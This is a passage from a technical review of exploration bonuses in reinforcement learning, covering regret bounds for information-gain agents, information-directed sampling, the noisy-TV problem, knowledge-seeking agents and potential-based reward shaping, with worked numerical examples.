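plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n. Here R is the range of values among the possible next states, and ℓ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of trials. Without this factor, a long enough run of bad luck could still make the agent abandon its best action. The corrected agent also drops the state-information term and always takes the action with the highest score.

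This limits regret because the sum of the bonuses grows only slightly faster than √T. The sum of T square roots is at most √(T × S), where S is the sum of the quantities inside them. In the two-armed example, the 10,000 pulls after the first yield only 4.6 nats of information in total, so the square roots add up to at most √(10,000 × 4.6), or about 215.

The exponent of one half is a compromise. A higher power of information gain shrinks too fast, which leads to the permanent mistakes described above, while a lower power shrinks too slowly, so the agent keeps testing bad actions. With the fourth root, for example, regret in some environments grows at least as fast as K^(3/4).

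Even with the correction, information gain is no better than existing methods when the goal is fixed. Kandemir and Çelikok's regret limit for calibrated active inference is √m times the limit for Bayes-UCBVI, which adds a confidence bonus based directly on the agent's uncertainty about each action's value. Here m is the greatest number of next states an action can lead to, so with 100 possible next states the limit is ten times as large. Information gain reflects uncertainty about every next state's probability, but the agent needs only one average over those states to value an action.

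### Goals chosen after the data

Knowing the whole distribution is useful when the agent does not yet know its goal. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely outcomes, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If a goal chosen in advance gives a reward of 1 for any of 50 particular outcomes, the agent's estimate of the action's value is typically wrong by about 0.016.

Suppose someone looks at the agent's data first and chooses a goal that assigns a value of 1 to every outcome that came up fewer than ten times. About 46 outcomes qualify, so the action's true value is about 0.46, but the estimate from the observed frequencies is about 0.33. A bonus of three times the typical error would add only 0.05. The information gain from trying the action again is about 0.044 nats, so a bonus of √(0.044/2), or about 0.15, would cover the shortfall of about 0.13.

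Kandemir and Çelikok study this with an imagined opponent that knows the environment's rules, sees the agent's data and sets a new goal and starting state before each episode. Against this opponent, the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Calibrated active inference with a uniform prior keeps regret growth close to √K because its bonus covers the estimation error for every goal at once.

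This protection can come with higher regret. In some environments with S states, an opponent that knows the rules and chooses the agent's goals can raise any agent's regret by a factor of about S^(1/4), or about √S if the agent does not use past goals as evidence about the environment. With 10,000 states, these factors are about 10 and 100. Calibrated active inference is subject to the larger factor because it treats goals as preferences and does not learn from them, even though the opponent's choice of goals reveals something about the rules.

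Kandemir and Çelikok point out that older methods, which keep a confidence region around the whole distribution of next states, give the same kind of protection as information gain, so its advantage over Bayes-UCBVI isn't unique. If the goals change from episode to episode but the opponent fixes them all in advance, ordinary visit counts are enough to keep regret from rising.

An agent may also have to explore before it has a goal. According to earlier work that Kandemir and Çelikok cite, the number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the number of states if it could later be given any goal. If the goal will come from a limited list fixed in advance, the number grows only in proportion to the number of states. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the exploration needed by listing the possible goals beforehand.

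### Sufficient curiosity

Eight months before Kandemir and Çelikok's paper, Li and colleagues had proved apparently more favourable results for the same kind of agent. Their agent maximises

weight × information gain − expected regret,

where the expected regret is its own estimate of how far an action's outcome will fall short of the best one. They prove that the agent finds the truth and limits its regret if it has "sufficient curiosity", which means that on every trial

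weight ≥ the smallest value of (expected regret / information gain) among the available actions.

At least one action always has an information bonus at least as large as its expected regret. The agent takes the action with the best score, so the same is true of the action it takes.

For learning, Li and colleagues consider an agent with a finite list of hypotheses. It can't learn more in total than its initial entropy H₀, so its expected regret adds up to at most the largest weight times H₀. They also assume that the false hypotheses predict more regret than the true one, by at least some average amount A. It then takes at most

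largest weight × H₀ / (A ε)

trials for the expected probability of the false hypotheses to fall to ε. With six equally likely hypotheses, a weight of 2, A equal to 1 and ε equal to 1%, this comes to 358 trials.

The proof needs a correction because H₀ limits the total information gain only on average over all the hypotheses that might be true, while the theorem concerns one particular hypothesis being true. If the agent starts confident in something false, it can expect to gain information even while its entropy rises, as in the Tiger problem. Dividing the limit by the prior probability of the true hypothesis repairs the argument but raises the number of trials in the example to 2,150. The proof also limits the probability of the false hypotheses only on average over all the trials, which is enough because their probability never rises in expectation when the model is correct.

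For regret, they study an agent that learns an unknown smooth function from noisy observations. They show that with high probability its regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- the largest weight times the most information that T observations could provide;
- a term that grows as the square root of T times that information;
- the total error in the agent's estimates of regret.

Whether the limit is useful depends on the first term, because the required weight can grow with the number of trials. Suppose B is the best arm, A provides no information, and the agent's estimate of B's average happens to be right. The agent could estimate regret from its uncertainty about B's average alone, or it could also count the random variation in B's payouts as regret. The table shows what sufficient curiosity requires in each case.

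| Pulls of B | Weight required, ignoring payout noise | First term of the limit, per trial | Weight required, counting payout noise | First term of the limit, per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.63 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.37 | 161 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.17 | 1,597 | 5.5 |

The required weight grows as √n if the agent ignores payout noise, and the limit on regret per trial falls towards zero. If the agent counts the noise, the weight grows in proportion to n and the limit becomes useless.

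The second case applies beyond this example. Suppose the expected regret of every action is always at least some positive constant c. Under sufficient curiosity, the largest weight times the total information must then be at least cT, so the first term grows at least in proportion to T. Li and colleagues' bandit experiment meets this condition because the agent measures regret as the distance between a noisy payout and the best possible value. With noise of 0.05, c is about 0.04. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee sublinear regret there, though the agent may still achieve it.

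The two papers are compatible because Li and colleagues assume that the weight is always large enough, while Kandemir and Çelikok prove only that no fixed weight can be large enough in every environment. When the agent's estimate of regret ignores noise, both analyses suggest a weight that grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials.

Two of Li and colleagues' practical recommendations conflict. They advise raising the weight when information gain is small, but also starting with a large weight and lowering it as the agent becomes confident. Information gain is small once the agent is confident, so both recommendations apply at the same time. Lowering the weight then makes the bonus shrink even faster than 1/n, which increases the risk of abandoning the best action.

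### An adaptive weight

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the same researchers combine both pieces of advice in one formula:

weight = k × (share of the initial uncertainty that remains) × (typical ratio of expected regret to information gain).

The agent calculates the ratio for each available action that is informative enough, then takes a chosen percentile of the results. The constant k sets the overall strength, and the designer also fixes a minimum and a maximum weight.

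The formula largely solves the problem of reward scale. If a designer multiplies all payoffs by 1,000, the ratio rises by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same unless the weight reaches one of its fixed limits. Over many trials, however, the ratio tends to rise while the remaining uncertainty falls, and nothing ensures that their product grows as fast as low regret requires. A maximum weight would eventually stop the growth anyway. Li and colleagues list deriving good adaptive schedules as an open problem.

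The adaptive schedule was tested on three simulated monitoring tasks, such as locating a chemical source for a response team. The best fixed weight was 0.1 in one task, 0 in another and 5 in the third. Across the settings tested, the adaptive schedule came within 5% of the best result 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed weights.

A weight of 0 could perform best because the agent's objective already included how much each measurement was expected to improve the final decision, so an information bonus partly counted the same benefit twice. A weight of 5 performed best where the agent had to keep looking for sources that were weak and unlikely but would do great damage if missed. A schedule that lowers the weight as overall uncertainty falls is poorly suited to that task.

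### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy avoid an exchange rate altogether. On each trial, their *information-directed sampling* chooses the probabilities with which to take each action so as to minimise

(expected regret)² / information gain about which action is best.

Suppose an agent chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain about which action is best. It would make the same choices if it divided the unsquared regret by the square root of the information gain. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 also leaves its choices unchanged, because every ratio grows by a factor of a million. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the expected regret on each trial is at most √(Ψ × information gain). The total information gain can't exceed the agent's initial entropy H about which action is best, so the total expected regret over T trials is at most √(Ψ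 T H).

The method can also use actions that UCB and Thompson sampling ignore. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, exactly one of many arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm, so its reward identifies the winner. UCB and Thompson sampling never take this action because they choose only actions that might be best, and its reward is always lower than the winning arm's.

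"Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling" gives an example in which one of 100 arms has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. An extra action gives a small reward whose size reveals the winning arm. Thompson sampling and UCB never take this action because it is never the best one. They try one arm after another and lose 49.5 in reward on average before finding the winner. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once, loses about 0.97 on average, and then always pulls the winning arm. It minimizes the ratio of squared expected loss to information gained, which is 0.21 for the extra action and 17.5 for any ordinary arm.

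The example is less favourable to information-directed sampling than it looks, because an agent that maximised only its next expected reward would also take the extra action. That action's average reward is 0.026, compared with 0.01 for an untried arm. If its reward were a thousandth as large, the reward-maximising agent would ignore it, but information-directed sampling would still take it first.

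Information-directed sampling also gives weight to evidence that is useful only when combined with later evidence. Suppose one arm pays out half the time, and another has a 0.2 probability of paying out 75% of the time and a 0.8 probability of paying out 25% of the time. A single win on the uncertain arm raises its expected payout rate only from 35% to 46%, so one pull has no decision value because it can't change which arm looks better. The *knowledge gradient* algorithm, which adds up the benefit of one observation over all the remaining trials, therefore never pulls the uncertain arm. It loses 0.05 per trial on average, however many trials there are. Information-directed sampling pulls the uncertain arm a third of the time at first.

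Russo and Van Roy report that their method also did better than UCB and Thompson sampling in simulations of standard bandit problems, where those algorithms already work well. The method looks only one trial ahead because a longer plan would be too hard to compute, and even the information gain can be difficult to calculate when there are many actions. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long series of trials in which early and late rewards count equally, so it may explore too much for an agent that heavily discounts the future.

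## Which uncertainty an agent should be paid to reduce

Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. An agent that has never seen a reward can't tell which information would help it choose, so most exploration bonuses reward something broader, such as novelty, surprise or any kind of learning. If the environment contains irreducible noise, some of these bonuses reward the agent for watching the noise.

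### The noisy TV

The noisy-TV problem is named after a television that shows only static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes two forms of it. The TV may already be on, or the agent may have a remote control and switch the TV on by accident. In both cases, each new picture is unpredictable and there is no pattern to learn.

We can compare the common bonuses using a screen that turns black or white at random, with equal probability. The agent doesn't know the probability of white and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table shows the bonus it expects for watching one more frame if half the frames so far were white.

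| Bonus | Formula | First frame | After 10 frames | After 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√(N(o) + 1) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| Prediction error | (o − ô)² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surprise | −ln q(o) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Learning progress | error before learning from the frame − error after | 0.028 | 0.0015 | below 0.000001 |
| Parameter information gain | mutual information between θ and o | 0.193 | 0.040 | 0.0005 |
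| Empowerment | largest possible mutual information between actions and a later observation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here o is the new frame (0 for black, 1 for white), N(o) is how often the agent has already seen that frame, ô is the agent's prediction, q(o) is the probability the agent gave to the frame, and θ is the unknown probability of white. The bonuses have different units, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

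Prediction error and surprise persist because the agent can't do better than a forecast of 50%, while learning progress and information gain shrink because there is soon little left to learn about θ.

The visit-count bonus fades only because this screen can show just two pictures. A screen of 20 dots, each black or white, can show about a million. An agent that watched 1,000 random frames on it would see less than one repeat on average, so nearly every frame would count as new.

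Empowerment measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence what it observes later. It is zero here because the agent can't affect the screen. If the agent had a remote control that turned the screen black or white on command, empowerment would be 0.693 nats at every step, even after the agent knew what each button did, because empowerment rewards control rather than learning.

Agents that see images usually estimate these quantities with neural networks. Random network distillation, for example, trains one network to copy the output of another that has fixed random weights. The copying error is small for familiar images, so it works much like a visit count. Another method trains several prediction models and rewards the agent where they disagree. When outcomes are pure noise, the models all learn to predict the same average, so their disagreement fades even though their prediction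 errors remain.

### From prediction error to learning progress

In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 standard test environments, including Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. Many still scored surprisingly well. But when the researchers put a TV in a maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically.

Information gain was harder to compute for neural networks. In 2016 a method called VIME approximated it by keeping a probability distribution over the network's weights. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) compared an agent that sought reward and information gain about its model's parameters with two others. One sought only reward, and the other sought reward and transitions whose outcomes its model predicted would be highly variable.

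In Mountain Car, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to build up speed by rocking back and forth, and the only reward is at the top. The agent that sought information reached the top in its first episode and kept doing so. On average, the other two failed to learn the task in 25 episodes. In a second task, catching a ball in a cup, all three did about equally well, probably because random movements were enough to find the reward. The experiment showed that information gain could guide exploration. It did not test whether an agent seeking information would resist distraction, because neither task had a noisy TV.

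*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the work since then as a shift from rewarding surprise to rewarding understanding. The method that Hou and colleagues propose is an example. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The agent's reward is

expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

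When the agent faces static, both versions do equally badly, so the reward averages zero. With noise added to the environments, the agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in several Atari games than agents using earlier methods.

Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem sets only a lower limit. It guarantees some reward whenever the agent learns something, but doesn't rule out a large reward for learning very little.

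Some other methods pass simple versions of the test. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses learned representations of how states follow one another to reward exploration. Its agent visited every cell of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a region of randomly changing colours.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

The same problem had already appeared in theoretical work on ideal agents. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent with no external reward. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and tries to explore its world as well as possible.

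Its objective is expected surprise. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, the agent maximises the average of −ln ξ, where ξ is the probability that its mixture of possible environments gives to what it observes. This average has two parts:

expected surprise = information gain about the environment + irreducible noise.

If every environment the agent considers is deterministic, the second part of expected surprise, which comes from randomness, is zero, and seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. Orseau proved that his agent explores optimally in this case. In a random environment, this part can be the larger one. Suppose a lever would reveal which of two equally likely rules governs a machine, while a screen beside it shows 20 random dots. Pulling the lever has an expected surprise of 0.693 nats. Each frame has an expected surprise of 13.9 nats,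 even after the agent has learned that the dots are random, so the agent never pulls the lever. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his first agent might stare at a detuned TV forever.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) removes the noise from the objective, so that the agent maximises only information gain. The lever is still worth 0.693 nats, but the screen is worth nothing once the agent knows that it is random.

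*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that the surprise-seeking version can fail even without noise if the probabilities of the possible observations add up to less than 1. This can happen when an environment is a program that may stop producing output.

Rewarding an agent for predicting well would cause the opposite problem, because the agent could move to a place where nothing ever changes. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to go there, since it would learn nothing.

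### Whether one history can stand in for another

Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by what an agent's experience reveals about actions it didn't take. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows a random colour and whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

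Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether someone with only the first policy's history could use it to produce an imitation of the second's that has nearly the right probabilities in every possible world. The imitator may add randomness and use a longer history, but doesn't know whether or when the alarm will ring. This extends Blackwell's comparison of experiments to whole policies.

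An inspecting agent's history passes this test, so inspecting provides everything that playing does. The imitator copies the alarm signals and generates the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse fails because the history of an agent that chose play mode can't replace the answer it skipped. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never, and any method of guessing the answer is wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. The error is the largest difference in the probability of any event, in the worst world. If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest achievable error is (1 − s)/2.

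Several common bonuses nevertheless favour playing:

- Surprise treats the two first observations as equal, at 1.386 nats each, although half of the surprise in inspection mode comes from the answer about the alarm. In play mode, the random colours then add another 0.693 nats every second step. An agent that maximises discounted surprise always chooses to play.
- A visit-count bonus favours play mode for every horizon of at least 64 steps, because the dark display keeps producing the same observation. Over 100 steps, an agent that keeps pressing one button in play mode earns about 30, while an inspecting agent earns at most about 20.
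- Empowerment favours play mode because the buttons control the digits. In inspection mode they control nothing.

Viteri and colleagues find similar failures in small, separate examples. An agent rewarded for spreading its time over many states chooses a random state over one that would reveal how its environment works.

Information gain favours inspection for every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1, but both modes score the same if the agent sums it without discounting over an unlimited future. In the example, the agent gives a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. Its initial entropy is 1.386 nats, and listening alone eventually removes all of it on average. After ten silent checks, an agent that skipped inspection gives a later alarm a probability of only about 0.1%.

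Whether that remaining doubt matters depends on how the policies are compared. Viteri and colleagues require a good imitation in every world, including very unlikely ones. If the error is instead averaged across worlds, weighted by the agent's prior, the two policies become equivalent in the long run. An agent that trusts its prior may therefore accept the tie, though it would still want to inspect if it had to decide early.

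### When slow learning pays more

Orseau and colleagues also proposed rewards based on other measures of how far beliefs move. Viteri and colleagues test these on a machine with four unknown facts, each equally likely to be true or false. One action reveals all four at once. Another reveals three, one at a time, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. In the table, q is the probability of each combination before an update and p is its probability afterwards.

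| Reward for each update | Formula | Total for four facts at once | Total for three facts in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (nats) | Σ p ln(p/q) | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| Squared change | Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour learning less. Each fact the agent learns separately rules out half of the remaining combinations and doubles the probability of the rest, which is an absolute change of 1. Three such updates add up to 3, while learning everything at once gives only 1.88. Frankel and Kamenica's order condition identifies the same flaw, but here the agent gives up a fact permanently instead of only delaying. Both rewards favoured inspection in the alarm problem, so a designer who tested them only there would have missed the flaw.

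Information gain and squared change meet Frankel and Kamenica's condition, so an agent gets no extra reward for splitting up the same learning. Viteri and colleagues prove that the expected totals of both measures always increase when exploration strictly improves, if there are finitely many possible worlds, each has a positive prior probability, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. The proof covers any strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs.

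Discounting can reverse the preference. Suppose one action reveals a single fact now, and another reveals both that fact and a second one, but only after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later information is worth 0.48 nats, so the agent prefers the 0.693 nats available now.

For infinitely many worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score from imitation errors. They list experiments the agent could have run, measure how badly its history imitates each, and subtract a weighted average of the errors from 1. The score always rises when exploration strictly improves, but no algorithm can compute it in general. A designer also has to choose the weights, which matter when an agent can learn either of two facts but not both, because the imitation test doesn't rank either choice above the other.

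The evidence that this score would help in practice is limited. One version, which minimised average imitation error over three steps, was compared with squared change on 22 small problems. It prepared better for four-step experiments in 18 of them, did worse in two and tied in two. But Viteri and colleagues designed this comparison after looking at the problems. An earlier benchmark, with its criteria fixed in advance, produced no wins over squared change.

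Learning progress has a different weakness. One version, *compression progress*, rewards an agent when an update lets it describe its past observations more briefly. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world and the other produces a random digit, and the machine then repeats its first output forever. A compressor without information about which button is which can't distinguish the two histories. For any compressor the designer fixes in advance, some wiring of the buttons gives the highest possible score to a policy that presses the uninformative one.

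Viteri and colleagues treat the random digit as noise because it isn't one of the differences between their possible worlds. One could also count the digit, once drawn, as a fact about the machine, and the histories alone don't determine which treatment is right.

### How the agent's model defines noise

Orseau argued in the MIRI interview that an agent can fake reward but not knowledge. It might seize control of its own reward signal, but it can't plant new knowledge in its environment, because it already knows what it would plant. This holds for an ideal agent whose hypotheses include the truth. Practical agents calculate information gain from a simpler model, so they can expect to learn things that they never learn.

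An agent that wrongly believed a slot machine's fixed average payout was drifting would expect to keep learning from every pull, however long it had played. An agent rewarded for measured learning progress would be less easily misled, because its reward would depend on whether its predictions actually improved.

The model also determines whether state information gain includes noise. If an agent can see its state exactly, it is uncertain where its next action will lead and then finds out. Kandemir and Çelikok show that in this case

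state information gain = parameter information gain + average noise in the transitions.

Learning removes an agent's uncertainty about the parameters but not the noise. Suppose a screen turns black or white at random, with equal probability, at every step. If the agent treats the colour as sensor noise, watching the screen gives it no information about the state. If it treats the colour as part of the state, it gains 0.693 nats at every step, no matter how long it watches. Standard active inference adds a separate reward for information gained about the parameters, so it counts that gain twice and still rewards the agent for observing noise.

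Parameter information gain can also fade slowly. Suppose the agent watching the screen of 20 random dots models each dot as independent, with its own unknown probability of being white. The information gain from one frame then falls from 3.9 nats to about 0.01 after 1,000 frames. If the agent instead gives each of the million possible pictures its own unknown probability, the gain starts at 0.42 nats and hardly falls in 1,000 frames. The agent does learn how often each picture appears, but this knowledge is useless.

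Kandemir and Çelikok prove that seeking information can reduce an agent's reward throughout its life. Their agent knows how its actions affect the hidden state, which observations belong to which state, and what reward each state gives, but not how often each observation appears. It therefore prefers a worse action that leads to many different observations. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes if there are enough possible observations to keep it learning. For 1,000 episodes, 2,002 are enough.

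### Subtracting the noise

One response is to penalise noise explicitly. PRIME, the method in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, aims to maximise

parameter information gain − λ × expected noise in the next state,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent explores while it has something to learn, then settles where outcomes are predictable. Its designers wanted one objective for two kinds of environment: a maze, where the agent should explore, and a grid of randomly moving butterflies, where it should learn to catch them without chasing unpredictability.

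The penalty makes the agent avoid noisy situations, even ones it could learn from, instead of only ignoring the noise. For a slot machine with a completely unknown payout rate, the first pull has an information gain of 0.193 nats and an expected noise of 0.5 nats. If λ is above 0.39, the objective is negative, and an agent that could stay somewhere fully predictable would never try the machine. PRIME reduces this problem by withholding the penalty when the states that follow still look new.

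The practical version also relies on someone's judgement, made in advance, about which part of the state to count. Its designers first considered estimating information gain from disagreement among several networks. But the networks became so similar during training that their disagreement fell to about one ten-millionth, so almost everything registered as familiar. PRIME therefore uses a visit count. It counts only the part of the state that the agent controls, so that random events, such as the butterflies' movements, don't register as new each time.

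### Estimates and targets an agent can satisfy too easily

An approximation can also make learning look greater than it is. In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) study models that predict their own internal representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. To stop such a model from representing everything the same way, designers add a term that keeps the entropy of its representations high. This entropy is hard to calculate, so they estimate it.

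Some common estimates of entropy are upper bounds, and training can raise an upper bound without raising the entropy itself. One such estimate adds up the logarithms of the features' variances and ignores correlations. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, it is 1.96 nats too high, because the second feature adds almost no information to the first. Raising a lower bound is safer because it raises the minimum that the true entropy could be. Arnez and Gomez-Villa's argument is theoretical and concerns how a model learns representations, but a bonus based on an upper bound of this kind would have the same weakness.

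Even an exact score fails if the agent can choose an easy target. Suppose an agent sorts what it sees into categories and prefers the categories whose labels it predicts best. Half of the mushrooms it finds are poisonous, and it can't tell which kind will come next. Each mushroom brings 0.693 nats of surprise if the agent labels edible and poisonous ones separately, and none if it calls them all "mushroom". The agent therefore prefers the single label, and later observations never count against this choice because it labels those "mushroom" too.

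Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the regret of an agent of this kind can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever rule it uses to explore. Keeping the entropy of the labels high would stop the agent from using one label for everything, but wouldn't ensure that it gave different labels to things that call for different actions.

They recommend judging every set of categories by the same external target, the agent's expected reward. An existing algorithm called GOLF does this by keeping all the estimates of future reward that fit the agent's experience nearly as well as the best available one, then following the most optimistic. An estimate that treats all mushrooms alike makes errors that a better one avoids, so the agent eventually discards it. If one of the candidate sets of categories is correct and rewards depend only on the hidden state, regret grows only slightly faster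 than the square root of the number of steps.

This remains true if the goal changes before every episode, as long as the agent knows the current goal, because it can reassess all its past experience using the new rewards. An agent that has to explore before it has any goal needs another way to decide what is worth learning.

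## Adding a bonus without changing the best policy

Designers usually add an exploration bonus to help the agent find more reward. But an agent that maximises the sum of reward and bonus may keep collecting the bonus instead. Some bonuses avoid this because any amount added is later subtracted, so they can guide a learner without changing which policy is best.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that represents how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

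F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a path of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᴺ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the path never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(first state) for every policy, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

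Suppose an agent starts in room A and at each step can either stay where it is or move from A to B, B to C, or C to A. Only staying in C gives a reward, which is 1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To help the agent find C, a designer adds a bonus of 2 for each move from A to B and from B to C. The best policy is now to keep cycling through the three rooms instead of staying in C.

The designer could instead set potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for A, B and C. The first two moves then earn 1.8 and 1.6, but returning to A loses 4, and staying in C loses 0.4 per step.

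| Plan | Task reward | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to C and stay | 8.1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Keep circling | 0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of bonus can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

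A potential-based bonus helps by changing when the agent is rewarded. The agent in room A gets a bonus of 1.8 for its first move towards C, before it has found the reward there. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonus but adds the potential to its initial value estimates. The bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate of value, which experience can correct.

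The best potential for each state is its true value. In the example, potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10 make the combined reward and bonus exactly 0 for the right move in each room and negative for every wrong move. An agent that looked only one step ahead would then act optimally. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem.

### Potentials over what the agent has learned

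A potential that depends only on the agent's location can't reward learning. A robot that reads a sign twice is in the same place both times, but it learns only from the first reading. To reward learning, the potential has to depend on the agent's beliefs or its history, which Bayes-adaptive planning treats as part of the state.

In the Tiger problem with one choice of door, for example, the potential could be −50 times the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and zero once the agent has opened a door. Each listen then adds a bonus of 50 per nat by which entropy falls, or subtracts 50 per nat by which it rises. Opening a door adds 50 per nat of entropy that remains. The bonuses always total 50 × 0.693, or about 35, however often the agent listens.

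An unlimited planner with this bonus still follows the optimal policy, whereas an ordinary bonus of 50 per nat, which has no final deduction, makes it listen too long. The ordinary bonus does make a planner that looks only one listen ahead act optimally, but the final deduction removes that benefit. The planner goes back to listening once and opening a door, because every plan it considers ends with opening a door and so has the same total bonus. The potential-based bonus can only help agents that don't foresee the deduction.

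Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, develop the general theory. They split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

value of opportunity = V(s, initial beliefs),

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, initial beliefs).

Here V is the expected reward of a Bayes-optimal agent. A bonus for approaching a visible goal signals the first part of V, while visit counts and information gain signal the second. On this view, a bonus misleads an agent when it matches neither part well. For instance, information gain is a good signal only where most of what the agent can learn is useful.

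Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of reward per step. A nearby bush provides 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and each move between the plants loses 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while tasting the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. A learner that plans as if its beliefs will never change doesn't consider returning, so it values moving to the bush at only 280 and stays on the weed.

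On the bush, the value of opportunity is 637. If the caterpillar finds food there, its total value rises to 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If the bush is empty, the total falls to 394 and the value of information is −243, even though the caterpillar now knows to go back. This measure therefore depends on whether the news is good as well as whether it is useful. Averaged over both outcomes, the value of information is about 18, which is what the caterpillar would gain by knowing at once whether the bush has food instead of tasting it first.

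Lidayan and colleagues then extend the 1999 theorem to bonuses of the form

F = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step earlier).

These bonuses never change which way of learning is Bayes-optimal, by the same cancellation as before. Any other kind of bonus changes it in some environment. To see why, suppose a bonus gives Δ more for some action than the matching potential would. Then one can build an environment in which a different action gives Δ/2 more reward, and the bonus makes the agent choose the worse action.

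The researchers tested the theorem on a program that trains other learning agents. Each agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, without knowing which was which. Untrained agents switched machines too often, so the researchers used a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. The program then found agents with low regret sooner and still ended up with the optimal strategy. When the researchers gave the same count directly as a bonus, the program settled on agents that stayed with the first machine to pay out, even when it was the bad one, losing 0.8 in expected reward on every later pull.

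### Bonuses that run out

Most learning agents spend many episodes in one environment and remember what they learned in earlier ones. Resetting the potential to zero after each episode would take back the bonus for knowledge that is still useful. Without a reset, the total bonus for an episode includes γᴺφ(final history), which depends on what the agent did.

Lidayan and colleagues show that adding the bonus does no lasting harm if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the bonus can barely change how policies compare. A policy that then maximises reward plus bonus is also close to the best for reward alone. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or guarantee that the agent will find such a policy.

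In one test, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried, and the discount factor was 0.9. Trying a new lever gave a bonus 0.9 higher than repeating an old one, but lowered the bonus for every later pull by 0.1. After discounting, those later losses total 0.9 and cancel the gain, so the bonus added nothing overall. Across 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one, then settled on the rewarding lever. Agents given a bonus for the variety of their last ten pulls kept leaving the rewarding lever to collect it.

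A second test used a version of Mountain Car in which the car receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the top of the hill or 200 steps have passed.

- When the researchers paid the car 4 times its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal. Anywhere more than 0.25 from the bottom, the bonus exceeded the penalty.
- Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car had to repay the bonus each time it rolled back to gather speed.
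- Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far as the potential worked best. The car explored further early on and learned to reach the goal sooner.

Episodes ended early when the car reached the goal, so the researchers had to account for the remaining bonuses at that moment. Otherwise the total would have depended on the episode's length.

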